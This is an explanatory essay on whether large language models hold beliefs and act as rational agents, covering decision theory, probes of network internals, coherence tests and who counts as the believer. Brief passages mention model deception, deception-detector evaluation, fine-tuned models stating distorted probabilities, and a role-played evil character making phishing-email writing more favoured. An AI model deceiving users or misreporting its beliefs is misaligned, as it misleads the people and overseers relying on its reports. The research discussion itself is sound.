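# Do large language models represent the world and act as rational agents? How their beliefs and decisions can be tested

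## The two questions and where the research programme comes from

Large language models are neural networks that produce text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Since the early 2020s, philosophers, economists and computer scientists have been studying whether we can describe these models in terms of beliefs and wants, as we describe people, well enough to predict what they will do. Their two questions are whether a model holds a coherent picture of the world and whether it chooses as an agent with beliefs and goals would. Both can be stated fairly exactly in decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. Researchers test them by examining a model's answers, its choices and the activity inside its network.

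One small case contains most of the difficulty. A researcher asks a model how likely some event is, and the answer is 60%. In a separate conversation the researcher offers the model a bet on the same event: two points gained if it happens, one point lost if it does not. The model turns the bet down. At 60%, ten bets of this kind would on average win six times and lose four, for a net gain of eight points, so the refusal looks like a mistake. The case comes from an economist and a computer scientist, Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, who ask whether it shows that the model never held a coherent belief in the first place. At least four explanations fit:

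- The model holds no belief about the event. The 60% and the refusal are separate pieces of text, and no common estimate lies behind them.
- The model has an estimate, but 60% is not it. If the figure that governs its choices is nearer 25%, the refusal is right and the report is wrong. Fine-tuning could bring this about, as Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, note, by leading a model to state systematically distorted probabilities.
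- The estimate really is 60%, and the model is averse to risk: losing one point weighs more than gaining two.
- The wording of the offer changed the choice. The same model might have acted if the prompt had told it to act whenever the chance exceeds one in three, which comes to the same thing for anyone who simply counts points. Researchers call this a framing effect.

Two answers are not enough to tell these apart. People also contradict themselves in this way, as Smolin and Wilder point out, and few observers conclude that people have no beliefs. So the useful question is how orderly a system's behaviour must be before attributing beliefs to it helps anyone predict what it will do.

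### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the example prompt "New Orleans is in". The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes the embeddings through many layers of computation. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the list for "Orleans" reflects the "New" before it. A small network then processes each list separately. The model uses the last token's list in the final layer to compute a probability for every token that could come next, which is high for "Louisiana" and very low for "aardvark". A program picks a likely token, adds it to the prompt and runs the computation again.

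Training sets the weights, the numbers that govern these computations. In pre-training, developers give the model the beginning of an existing passage and adjust the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. They repeat this over a large part of the text on the internet. Fine-tuning follows. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate several answers to the same prompt, and developers adjust the weights to make answers like the higher-rated ones more likely.

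Neither phase rewards true belief as such. Some sceptics, including the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, have therefore argued that a bare language model only predicts sequences and does not really know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a process selects for with how the resulting system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in at least some domains. Tracking the truth might likewise be a good way to predict text, but whether models do so is an empirical question.

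Token probabilities are distinct from beliefs about the world. When a model writes that there is a 60% chance of rain, the "60" is part of the text. The network assigns a separate probability to writing "60" rather than "70" at that point, and this probability concerns the next token, not the weather.

Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer, and every later token depends on that text. Because the program usually picks tokens with some randomness, two runs on the same question can reason differently and end at different figures. Researchers therefore distinguish the model, which is the weights, from an instance, which is one run of those weights with the text currently in its context. When Smolin and Wilder sampled several lines of reasoning about each case, about half of the variation in the resulting probabilities came from which line of reasoning the instance had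 written. The 60% and the refused bet may therefore come from two instances whose reasoning led to different conclusions.

However, separate conversations avoid a long-standing problem in experiments on humans, where asking people for their beliefs can change what they do next. A model's weights store nothing from earlier conversations, so Yamin and colleagues could ask for the probability in one conversation and the decision in another without the first answer affecting the second.

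### Credence, utility and coherence

Decision theory splits a choice into what the agent takes to be likely and what it wants. Belief here means credence, a degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes and so represents how strongly the agent prefers them. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

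$$EU(a) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta)\, u(a, \theta)$$

Here $a$ is an option, $\theta$ is a possible state of the world, $P(\theta)$ is the agent's credence in that state, and $u(a,\theta)$ is the utility of choosing $a$ if that state is the real one. A rational agent, in the standard sense, picks the option with the highest expected utility.

Suppose each point in the bet is worth one unit of utility. Accepting then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, compared with 0 for refusing, and is better whenever the credence is above one third. Now suppose instead that gaining two points raises utility by only 1 and losing one point lowers it by 2. The expected utility of accepting is then 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so an agent that really believes the event has a 60% chance should rationally refuse. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of? (2025)* reports that models'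 choices were roughly rational given their own stated chances of success, once the analysis allowed for a utility function over money.

A second bet would help distinguish risk aversion from a misreported belief. This bet reverses the first, so the model gains two points if the event does not happen and loses one if it does. An agent that maximises expected points and privately holds a credence of 25% should accept, since the bet is worth 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 = 1.25 points on average. The risk-averse agent with a credence of 60% should refuse this bet as well. If a model refused both bets, there would still be other possible explanations. For example, it might have learned in fine-tuning to avoid gambling whatever the odds, which is one reason experimenters vary the wording as well as the payoffs.

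A probability alone is not enough to choose an action. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who has passed none of nine courses and may drop out. Helping a student who would have stayed anyway costs 100, and failing to help one who then leaves costs 1,000. Helping is right whenever the probability of dropout exceeds 100 / (100 + 1,000), about 9%. If the two costs are swapped, the threshold rises to about 91%, so an estimate of 60% justifies helping under the original costs but not under the swapped ones. If the description omits one of the costs, the threshold cannot be calculated, and the proper response is to give the probability, name the missing cost and decline to decide.

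Coherence means that credences follow the rules of logic and probability, or that preferences follow the axioms of rational choice. Preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A is a typical violation for preferences. For credences, *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) reports that a model gave a probability of about 0.40 to one range of stock returns, 0.38 to the range next to it, and 0.82 to the two ranges together. The first two probabilities add up to 0.78, so no probability distribution matches all three numbers. We can tell this without knowing the stock's actual return.

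Many people dislike the word "belief" when it is applied to language models. Jessica Hullman's satirical dialogue *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* features a speaker who, under questioning, replaces "beliefs" with "subjective distributions", then "risk representations", "pseudo-probability vectors" and finally "states". The speaker had meant a probability distribution all along, which is the ordinary technical sense of "belief". One reader replied that the word still encourages people to treat a program as a person. Hullman, who is sceptical of claims that models have feelings, conceded that the vocabulary is messy either way.

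The technical sense does not make the question trivial, because a system can be perfectly predictable without having meaningful credences. A model that refused every bet would be easy to predict, but its refusals would give no information about what it considers likely. In a blog post on what he calls "LLM psychology", the computer scientist Bryan Wilder describes a scale that runs from a disordered agent, whose response to one situation gives no clue to its response in another, to an ideal maximiser of expected utility, whose every choice follows from its credences and utility function. Real systems, including people, fall somewhere in between. Wilder also thinks a standard of rationality is necessary, because an observer who may attribute sufficiently bizarre beliefs and desires can explain any behaviour, and the explanation then predicts nothing.

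### Why a good picture of the world does not make an agent

A world model is a system's internal representation of how an environment is arranged and how it changes, which the system uses to predict or act. People disagree about whether language models have one. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes three competing explanations for language models' success. They may have memorised their training data and retrieve it approximately, learned a very large number of brittle shortcuts, or acquired something like the robust models that humans seem to use to understand the world and act in it.

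Even if the last account is right for some system, that system may not want anything. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* discusses a network that other researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no description of the board or the rules. The network learned to produce mostly legal moves, and the researchers could use its internal activity to work out with high accuracy which squares were black, white or empty. This is good evidence that the network represents the board. But the training rewarded predicting the next move, not winning, so it gives no reason to expect the network to prefer winning to losing.

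The opposite combination is also possible. Andrews and Sarkar imagine a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster's probabilities are coherent. Someone who invested based on them could follow a steady plan, never contradict an earlier choice, and still lose a lot of money. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the economist Isaiah Andrews makes the general point that a model may satisfy every axiom of expected-utility theory while its beliefs and its utility function are both terrible.

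Andrews also describes a failure that falls between the two questions. A model could have coherent probabilities and orderly preferences but not combine them when it decides. This could also explain the refused bet. The 60% might be a sincere and well-founded estimate, and the model might consistently favour more points over fewer, but the computation that produced the refusal might have used neither the estimate nor the preference.

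Much of the motive for this research comes from AI safety. Deception means knowingly misleading someone, so testing a model for deception presupposes that it has beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein observe that the fear that powerful systems will pursue goals in conflict with humanity's presupposes that these systems have goals. Wilder argues that if such terms do not usefully apply to language models, many questions about alignment are badly posed and our intuitive ways of reasoning about these systems will fail.

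### The people and papers behind the programme

The earliest strand began in philosophy, with a focus on software other than language models. Winans reported in *Studying the decisions of artificial intelligence* (March 2022) that Ben Levinstein, a philosopher at the University of Illinois, had received a Mellon grant to learn from computer scientists and connect their work to decision theory. One example in his proposal was COMPAS, a program some American courts used to estimate whether an offender would commit another crime.

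The following year, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) examined two methods for reading a language model's beliefs from its internal activity. Both methods relied on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to extract a piece of information from a network. They found that the methods failed to generalise in very basic ways. They also argued that, for conceptual reasons, the methods were unlikely to work even if models have beliefs.

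In their 2024 paper, Herrmann and Levinstein specify what those methods should measure. They first explain why the tools that work on people do not carry over to language models. To find out whether a person thinks P more likely than Q, one can offer a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true. To get an exact credence, one can pay the person by a scoring rule under which reporting their true credence gives the highest expected payment. Under one such rule, a forecaster who announces probability $x$ receives $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if the event happens and $1-x^2$ if it does not. Someone whose credence is 0.6 expects 76 cents from announcing 0.6 and only 67 cents from announcing 0.9. A language model cannot receive the money, and nobody knows whether it would care about money if it could.

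Their answer was to look inside the network for a representation that works like a belief, and they proposed four criteria for recognising one: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They also thought there was too little behavioural evidence, since models at the time did not plan over long periods or act much in the world. That concern is now out of date, because models carry out long tasks as agents and there is plenty of behaviour to study.

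Levinstein and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, approached the subject through theories of mind. Their paper circulated from 2024 and appeared in the journal *Philosophy of AI* in 2026. They divide the problem into internal representations and dispositions to act, because nearly every theory of belief and desire requires some combination of the two. They find the evidence for internal representations quite strong, but leave open whether models have the required dispositions to act. That depends on whether a model's outputs are stable enough that pursuit of a goal explains them best, and the data they review, much of it from games, are suggestive but not decisive.

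Wilder's group at Carnegie Mellon University, with collaborators at Microsoft and the Toulouse School of Economics, returned to behavioural tests. In February 2026 Yamin and colleagues presented their tests as a way to apply the criterion of use. They accept that a model's preferences can't simply be assumed, so they test only whether there is any utility function under which a nearly rational agent, holding the probabilities the model reports, could have made the model's choices. In September Smolin and Wilder instead inferred one number per case, a latent belief, from some of a model's answers and choices and checked how well it predicted the others. It predicted them well for the most capable models. In part of that study the prompt gives the payoffs as instructions, so a mismatch between a model's answer and its bet may mean that it follows instructions badly rather than that it has no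 belief.

Andrews, who works at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also published a first version of the economists' proposal in February 2026. It rests on representation theorems, which prove that choices satisfy certain axioms exactly when they can be described as maximising some objective. This equivalence makes the theorems useful for testing, because a model that passes has met everything that the given standard of rationality implies for those data. The tester needs only the model's own responses, not the correct answers. Andrews and Sarkar then tried the idea on fifteen models' forecasts of stock returns. They treat coherence as a property of the responses, which may or may not correspond to beliefs in any deeper sense.

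The programme is spread across philosophy journals, economics manuscripts, machine-learning papers and Wilder's blog, and no single text sets out all of it. Its contributors differ on where the best evidence is. Herrmann and Levinstein recommend looking inside the network, and *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads (2026)* has since applied their four criteria to models' internals. Wilder's group regards tests on outputs as a useful complement because they also work on commercial models whose internals outsiders cannot see.

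The group's October 2026 paper moves from measuring coherence to training models for it. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues found that small models often act against their own stated probabilities, even in problems as simple as the one about the student. They therefore fine-tuned each model to keep the estimate it had given before any costs came up, and to choose the action that follows from it. The training target is always the model's own estimate and never the true outcome, so the procedure aims to make decisions fit the model's beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are correct.

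## What would count as a belief or a goal in a language model

Whether a model that answers "60%" has a belief depends partly on what a belief is, which philosophers disagreed about long before language models existed. Some look for an internal state that functions as a belief, while others ask whether we can predict the system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs. These approaches call for different experiments, and researchers using them can reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

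### Four criteria for a belief inside the network

Herrmann and Levinstein chose to look inside models because behavior is weaker evidence of belief in a model than in a person, and a model's internals are easier to examine. We infer people's beliefs from their behavior, helped by a shared evolutionary and cultural background, and until a few decades ago nobody could observe much inside a brain. A language model does not share that background, but researchers can read every number in its network, change any of them to see what happens to the output, and start again from the same state. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that many accounts of belief do not require any particular internal state, but they look for one partly because it would be useful. For example, if a model interviewed job candidates, its operators could check whether the reasons it gave for a recommendation were the real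 ones.

Researchers want to find a way the network marks sentences as true or false, or as likely to some degree, and uses those marks to determine what it writes. When a probe finds a candidate, they judge how closely it resembles a belief by four criteria, each of which is a matter of degree.

Under the accuracy criterion, the marks should mostly be correct on questions where we expect the model to know the answer. We attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain its success, and true beliefs would explain it. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that the beliefs be reasonable given the training data, since a developer could in principle train a model on falsehoods, but decided against it because reasonableness is much harder to test than truth. The questions also have to be easy, just as someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language would start with whether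 there are chairs in the room rather than with monetary policy.

Coherence requires the marks to be consistent with one another. If the network marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should do the same for "the dog is to the left of the cup". The method must also work on compound sentences, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". As with the stock forecasts, testers can check coherence without knowing the facts. For example, the credence that the Milky Way has an even number of stars and the credence that it has an odd number should add up to 1.

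A representation can be accurate on one set of sentences and still fail on coherence. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that separated true sentences from false ones with impressive accuracy. Their data included sentences like "Penguins can fly" but none like "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, about what guessing would achieve. The probes had evidently picked up something that accompanied truth in the original sentences but not in the negated ones. A network could also keep a perfectly coherent record of what is true in some fictional world, which would be inaccurate about ours. A record of what most Westerners believe is harder to rule out, because on a test of settled facts it might pass both criteria without being the model's own belief.

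Uniformity means that the same way of reading a model's internal representations of truth works whatever the subject. Suppose that true and false sentences about cities differ along one direction in the network's activity, and those about plants differ along another. A probe trained on cities would then give no guidance about plants, and the main purpose of such a probe is to find out what a model believes on questions where we don't already know. Herrmann and Levinstein report some weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found cases where the direction seemed to change even between positively and negatively phrased statements about cities. However, they regard the criterion as pragmatic, because a good theory of where in the network to look for each kind of sentence could make scattered representations readable.

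The last criterion is that the network must use the representation when it produces its output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. It recommends the umbrella. The researcher then alters the network's activity so that its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" shifts towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the representation.

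Use is the hardest criterion to test in general, because beliefs produce behaviour only in combination with goals. True beliefs are as useful to a model trying to deceive its user as to one trying to inform them, but the two models will write very different things. So a researcher who tests for use has to make an assumption about the model's goals.

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs should change over time. On the standard Bayesian view, an agent that learns $E$ and nothing stronger should move from its old credences $P_0$ to

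$$P_1(A) = P_0(A \mid E)$$

for every proposition $A$. They hesitate to demand anything like this while training is still changing the weights. Within one conversation it may be reasonable to expect some stability, so that a new piece of information does not generally knock out the beliefs the model already had.

### Representing the world and being disposed to act

Goldstein and Levinstein first ask what it takes for an internal state to represent anything. They draw five conditions from existing theories and argue that language models meet all of them.

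- Information. The state must carry information about the world, as smoke does about fire. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict definition, a state carries the information that something is so only if, given the state and suitable background conditions, its probability is 1. Other theorists only ask the state to raise the probability. In the network trained on Othello moves, probes misjudged just 1.7% of the squares.
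- Causal effect. The state must help to produce the system's behaviour. A successful probe does not establish this. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, a probe could recover the list of moves from the network's activity, learn the rules of Othello in its own training, and work out a board that the network itself never represented. Researchers therefore edit the activity, so that a black square reads as white, and check whether the predicted moves change to match.
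- Reasoning patterns. The states should interact in ways familiar from everyday psychology, where believing one thing leads to believing what follows from it. Here Goldstein and Levinstein draw on research into world models.
- Matching structure. Relations among the internal states should mirror relations among the things they represent. The evidence comes from studies of how models represent colours and directions.
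- Selection history. The states must have come to carry their information through something like natural selection. Training, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in favour of whatever works, is the obvious candidate.

These conditions are weaker than the four criteria in one respect. A network that represents "people" as plural can satisfy them, and editing that representation to singular should make it predict "is" instead of "are". This would not show that the network has a belief about grammar, because beliefs are about how things are and guide what the believer does.

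This is why Goldstein and Levinstein also demand stable dispositions to act. If a trivial rewording reverses a model's choice, attributing a goal to the model explains little about its behavior. They apply the demand for representation to the language model itself, and the demand for dispositions to act to the chatbot that developers build by sampling text from it. They also mention that our concepts of belief and desire may give no definite answer for systems so unlike the minds we are used to, in which case it may be better to ask which new concepts to adopt.

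### Judging by behaviour or by the inside

Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them, and treating it as rational, predicts its behaviour well enough. The attributed beliefs and desires must be coherent and fairly simple, and must yield accurate predictions without too much work. Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend applying this view to chatbots in a 2025 manuscript, *What Does ChatGPT Want?*. According to Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Lederman propose that chatbots want to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to achieve whatever goals the prompt specifies.

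Representationalism is the view that having a belief requires an internal state that carries the belief's content and plays the right causal role. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) cites the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs must be states that can be true or false and have causal powers. The sentences that some language agents store in memory are a simple example of such states, since they have meaning and directly affect what the agent does next.

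Both sides can often agree. Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy and the model later leaves the nuts out of a recipe. An interpretationist can say that the model believed the user was allergic, because this explains the recipe and predicts what the model will do when the user asks about restaurants. A representationalist may well accept this. But Beckmann and Butlin point out that in such cases a representationalist will also look for an internal state that represents the user as allergic and affects the model's processing.

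Interpretationists and representationalists would disagree about a model whose behaviour is orderly but whose internals are not. If Smolin and Wilder's latent beliefs keep predicting the model's answers and choices, an interpretationist has most of what they need to say that it has beliefs. A representationalist would still want to know whether a single internal state produces all these answers, or whether training tuned several unrelated mechanisms until they agreed. This matters in practice because unrelated mechanisms might stop agreeing in a situation unlike any in training. The two would also disagree about a model whose choices change with the wording, even though probes and edits reveal an internal state that accurately tracks truth and affects many of its answers. A representationalist can say that this model has beliefs and acts on them badly. An interpretationist will be reluctant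 to say so, because attributing beliefs to the model predicts so little of its behaviour.

A third group of philosophers thinks interpretability research cannot settle the matter. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) hold that finding a mechanism is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding a thought. It is not necessary because some of the reasoning may take place outside the thinker's head. To show that it is not sufficient, they describe researchers who find the image that most excites some neuron, see that it looks like a dog's snout, and conclude that the network detects snouts, when the label came from the researchers themselves. Similarly, if neurons in the shape of Argentina fired whenever you thought of Aristotle, you would not be thinking about Argentina. Editing experiments help because they show how the network uses a state, regardless of what the state looks like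 to us. We still need an argument that this use gives the state its content, and the conditions on representation are attempts to supply one.

Researchers who want to set the dispute aside can borrow the term "quasi-belief" from the philosopher David Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with the belief, whether or not the belief is genuine. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this definition is too easy to meet, since a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner would also have quasi-beliefs, and thinks that philosophers must eventually say whether a model has real beliefs. But attributing beliefs to a Roomba doesn't improve predictions of its behaviour, because the rule "It turns when it bumps into something" works just as well, while nobody has an equally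 short rule for a chatbot.

Thomas Hofweber and colleagues argued in 2024 that norms of coherence apply only to language models that aim at truth. A model that has only been pre-trained continues whatever text it receives, and if the text contradicts itself, a good continuation may do so too. Once a model has been fine-tuned to give truthful answers, incoherence is a fault. Hofweber and colleagues also proposed reading a model's credences from the probabilities it assigns to tokens that express assent. Token probabilities would then be evidence of belief after all, provided that the model is answering a question about the world and would assent only to what it believes.

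### The case for full attribution

Cappelen and Dever think that models like ChatGPT have the whole range of beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. They start with the observation that when you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. They then add ordinary connections between mental states, without first giving a theory of those states. Something that answers questions correctly usually knows the answers, and something that acts usually has goals. Anyone who accepts the observation but rejects these connections has to explain why we infer knowledge from a student's exam answers but not from a chatbot's.

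They treat producing the right words as evidence of a mind, and don't claim that it is all there is to having one. Their argument therefore allows that a mindless system could in principle produce the same words. Similarly, someone found standing over a corpse with a knife might be innocent, but the scene is no less incriminating. A sceptic has to name a feature, show that minds need it, and show that language models lack it.

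They argue that poor performance does not show that a model lacks a mind, since children invent things, give irrelevant answers and refuse to explain themselves, and nobody doubts that children have minds. On this reasoning, a refused bet could show at most that a model reasons badly about bets. This is a fair point about whether a model has a mind, but the failures still matter to anyone who attributes beliefs in order to predict behaviour, because beliefs with no regular connection to a model's choices would be of little use in predicting them, even if the model did have a mind.

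The weak point is the reliability of the observation. Cappelen and Dever argue that humans are extremely good at telling things with minds from things without, and put the success rate well above 99%. They say early chatbots such as ELIZA fooled people only briefly. But almost all of these successes involve people, animals and objects like refrigerators. In a footnote, they consider the worry that we may really be detecting people, who reliably have minds. If so, our record is weak evidence about a system trained on human writing, because it would seem like a person to us whether or not it had a mind.

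Cappelen and Dever attribute goals to language models as readily as beliefs. They think some goals are lasting, like answering questions helpfully, which presumably comes from reinforcement learning. Others last only for a task, like winning a game against the user. When they asked Claude whether it had any other wants, it listed five, including understanding its users and correcting its mistakes. This is weak evidence, because an assistant trained to sound helpful would produce such a list whether or not it had those wants. Evidence that a goal persists across tasks and changes what the model does, even when nobody has mentioned it, would be stronger.

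### Objections to attributing beliefs

The symbol grounding problem is how a model's internal states could be about rainbows or hammers when the model has read about them in its training text but has never seen a rainbow or held a hammer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) raise a related problem about words in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that a model's outputs have literal meanings only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that models cannot plausibly have intentions of the right kind. If they are right, the "60%" is not a statement.

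One reply is that people, too, borrow most of their meanings. Cappelen and Dever use the example of someone who thinks that quarks come in three colours. She has the thought only because she learned a sentence whose meaning other people had already fixed, yet it is still her belief. Hattiangadi and Schoubye consider and reject a similar reply, on which a model defers to ordinary usage. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine the suggestion that models pass on the meaning of human text, as a photocopier does. They think this can work even for new sentences. It has difficulty explaining how a name that a model makes up for a new thing refers to that thing, because no earlier human use could give the name its reference. The reference would be easy to explain if the model had beliefs and intentions, which an interpretationist can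 say it has.

So this argument partly returns to the one about interpretationism, because those who think that intentions require more than predictable behaviour will not accept the solution. Experimenters can still test whether the "60%" predicts the model's bets, regardless of where the words get their meaning.

Another familiar objection is that a language model is just predicting the next word. One reply is that this confuses the aim of training with the means the network found to achieve it. Cappelen and Dever point out that the objection also depends on the word "just". A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it is also worth a hundred dollars. A more careful sceptic would say that next-word prediction explains everything the system does. Cappelen and Dever respond that if "everything" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has conceded the point, and if it doesn't,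 the sceptic has assumed the conclusion. This response seems too quick, because the sceptic could describe the outputs neutrally, as strings of text, and try to show that memorised passages and shallow shortcuts account for them. Goldstein and Levinstein treat this as a separate challenge. They think it fails, but it can be tested, for example by giving models problems that their training data could not have contained. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace such disputes to deep disagreements about language and cognition, which may be why the same experiments so often fail to change either side's mind.

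Role play also complicates experiments. A language model can write as a physician, a Shakespearean villain or Charles Darwin, and on an influential view it is a simulator that produces characters to fit the context. A probability it states might therefore belong to the character rather than the model. Examining the model's internal activity can sometimes separate the two. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Sturgeon and colleagues, who found that a model's internal representations of truth stay largely the same when it convincingly plays a historical figure. But other work they cite suggests that internal representations can change with the character. Gilg and colleagues found a direction in a network's activity that tracks how much the model favours a task. The signal for writing a phishing email is weak when the model is in its usual role as an assistant, but strong when it plays an evil character.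 Lampinen and colleagues found that a direction for truth can also shift with the character. A probe may therefore detect the beliefs of whichever character the model is playing.

The last objection is Wilder's worry that sufficiently odd beliefs and desires can rationalise any behaviour. The model that turned down the bet may want to lose points. With animals we can rule out most such explanations, since we know roughly what a dog, for example, wants. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that we are often unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs, and many interpretations can therefore fit the same behaviour. In an ordinary conversation, the model only speaks, so if it contradicts itself, there may be no other behaviour to show which statement it believed.

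Interpretationists reply by restricting which interpretations are allowed. They assume that the system is mostly right about obvious matters, prefer simple sets of beliefs and desires, and require those sets to predict new behaviour. For example, a model that wanted to lose points would accept bets with terrible odds, which is easy to test. Chalmers adds that the system need not be consistent everywhere, as long as it has a consistent core. The problem is also less severe for models that work as agents, because interpreters can use their actions as well as their words. Even so, more than one interpretation may still fit, as when it is hard to tell risk aversion from a low credence.

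### Which entity holds the belief

A test of coherence compares at least two answers, and a mismatch is a fault only if both came from the same believer. This is rarely in doubt with people, but it is less clear with a language model, which may be holding thousands of conversations at once.

Chalmers prefers to attribute beliefs and goals to the thread, a series of instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before. As Beckmann and Butlin explain, he rejects the model itself, meaning the weights and the architecture, for three reasons: a model in this sense is an abstract object, it does not change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs fits. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because one server may process many conversations at once, and one conversation may move from a server in New York to another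 in Texas. A single instance is a better candidate, since it is not tied to particular hardware. But if a company switches a user from one model to another halfway through a chat, the instance changes, while on the thread view the user is still talking to the same quasi-agent.

Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, thinks that all these candidates fail. Each token comes from a separate pass through the network, and in his view only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one pass with the next. He calls the lasting conversation partner an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that far more information carries over between passes. The network stores intermediate results for every token, and attention retrieves them when the network processes later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, which is much smaller than today's leading models, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 connections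 to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers.

Some of the information in a model's stored results looks like an intention. Researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A representation of "rabbit" was active before Claude wrote the first word, and the line ended in "rabbit". If another model took over after two words, it would receive those words but not the stored results, and might choose a different rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that switching models replaces one mind with another. At least for a representationalist, this favours identifying the mind with the instance rather than the thread. An interpretationist might think the switch doesn't matter if the behaviour continued much as before.

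They then consider personas, meaning stable characters with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. A single conversation can push a model out of its assistant persona into a very different one, so even an instance may lack a consistent set of beliefs. Lu and colleagues prompted three open models to play 275 roles and recorded the average internal activity for each role. Out of several thousand dimensions, four accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles in one model, while in another it took nineteen. The main dimension ran from assistant-like roles, such as librarian, to roles like ghost and demon.

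Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B, using a conversation that had led the model to describe itself as conscious. They kept the text the same but altered the stored results from the model's earlier turns, shifting them towards the assistant persona. When asked who it was, the model said all ten times that it was a ghost in the machine with the original results, and all ten times that it was a language model with the altered ones. So the persona persisted at least partly through the network's stored activity, not just through the text. They describe the result as preliminary, and it is still unsettled whether personas have natural boundaries or blend into one another.

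If such minds do have boundaries, a mind might be the part of one conversation during which a single persona is active. But a new persona inherits everything stored under the old one, so the switch looks more like a change of character within one mind. Phineas Gage, a railway worker, kept his memories when his character changed after an iron rod went through his skull. Alternatively, a mind might be the machinery in the model that produces a given persona, in every conversation where that persona appears. A user who lost their account and got the same model to produce the same character would then have found the same mind again. Such a mind could believe contradictory things at once if two users had told it different stories. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times because of different experiences.

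The 60% estimate and the refused bet come from separate conversations, so whether they are inconsistent depends on who counts as the believer. If each instance is a separate believer, the mismatch is no more irrational than a disagreement between two people. If the believer is the assistant persona wherever it appears, the mismatch is a real inconsistency. Different experiences would hardly excuse it, because both conversations contain the same facts about the event and may differ only in the question and in which tokens the program picked by chance. On either view, a company deploying thousands of copies will care whether their answers are consistent, since it needs to know what the next copy will do.

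## What theorems allow us to infer from behaviour

Several theorems let us infer what an agent believes, wants or knows from what it chooses. Some show that if an agent's choices are orderly, a credence function and a utility function fit the agent. Others show that if an agent succeeds at many goals, its choices contain accurate information about its surroundings. Nobody disputes the standard proofs, but they apply only to systems that meet their assumptions, and language models meet some of these much better than others.

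### Dutch books and money pumps

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and a credence of 0.5 that it will not. If it buys bets at prices equal to its credences, it will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it rains and 50 cents for one that returns a dollar if it does not. It has spent $1.10, and exactly one of the bets will pay out, so it loses ten cents whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is called a Dutch book. If the two credences had added up to 0.9, a bookmaker could have bought both bets from the agent for 90 cents and collected a dollar.

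Preferences can have a similar fault. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar to swap what it has for something it prefers. If it starts with C, it pays a dollar for B, another for A, and a third to get C back. These trades, known as a money pump, leave it with what it started with and three dollars poorer, and nothing in its preferences stops it from repeating them.

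Both arguments assume that the agent accepts every trade that looks attractive on its own. A real agent may refuse to bet, or notice that it has been in the same position before. *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no theorem proves the stronger claim that any agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to follow a strategy worse than another one open to it. Some people in AI safety have said that theorems do prove this. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, for instance, proved that an agent whose preferences among lotteries satisfy certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. One axiom is that if you prefer X to Y, you also prefer a coin flip between X and Z to a coin flip between Y and Z. Their theorem does not show that an agent that breaks an axiom can lose money. Showing that requires a separate money-pump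 argument for each axiom, with its own assumptions about which trades the agent will be offered and how far ahead it looks.

### Savage's theorem

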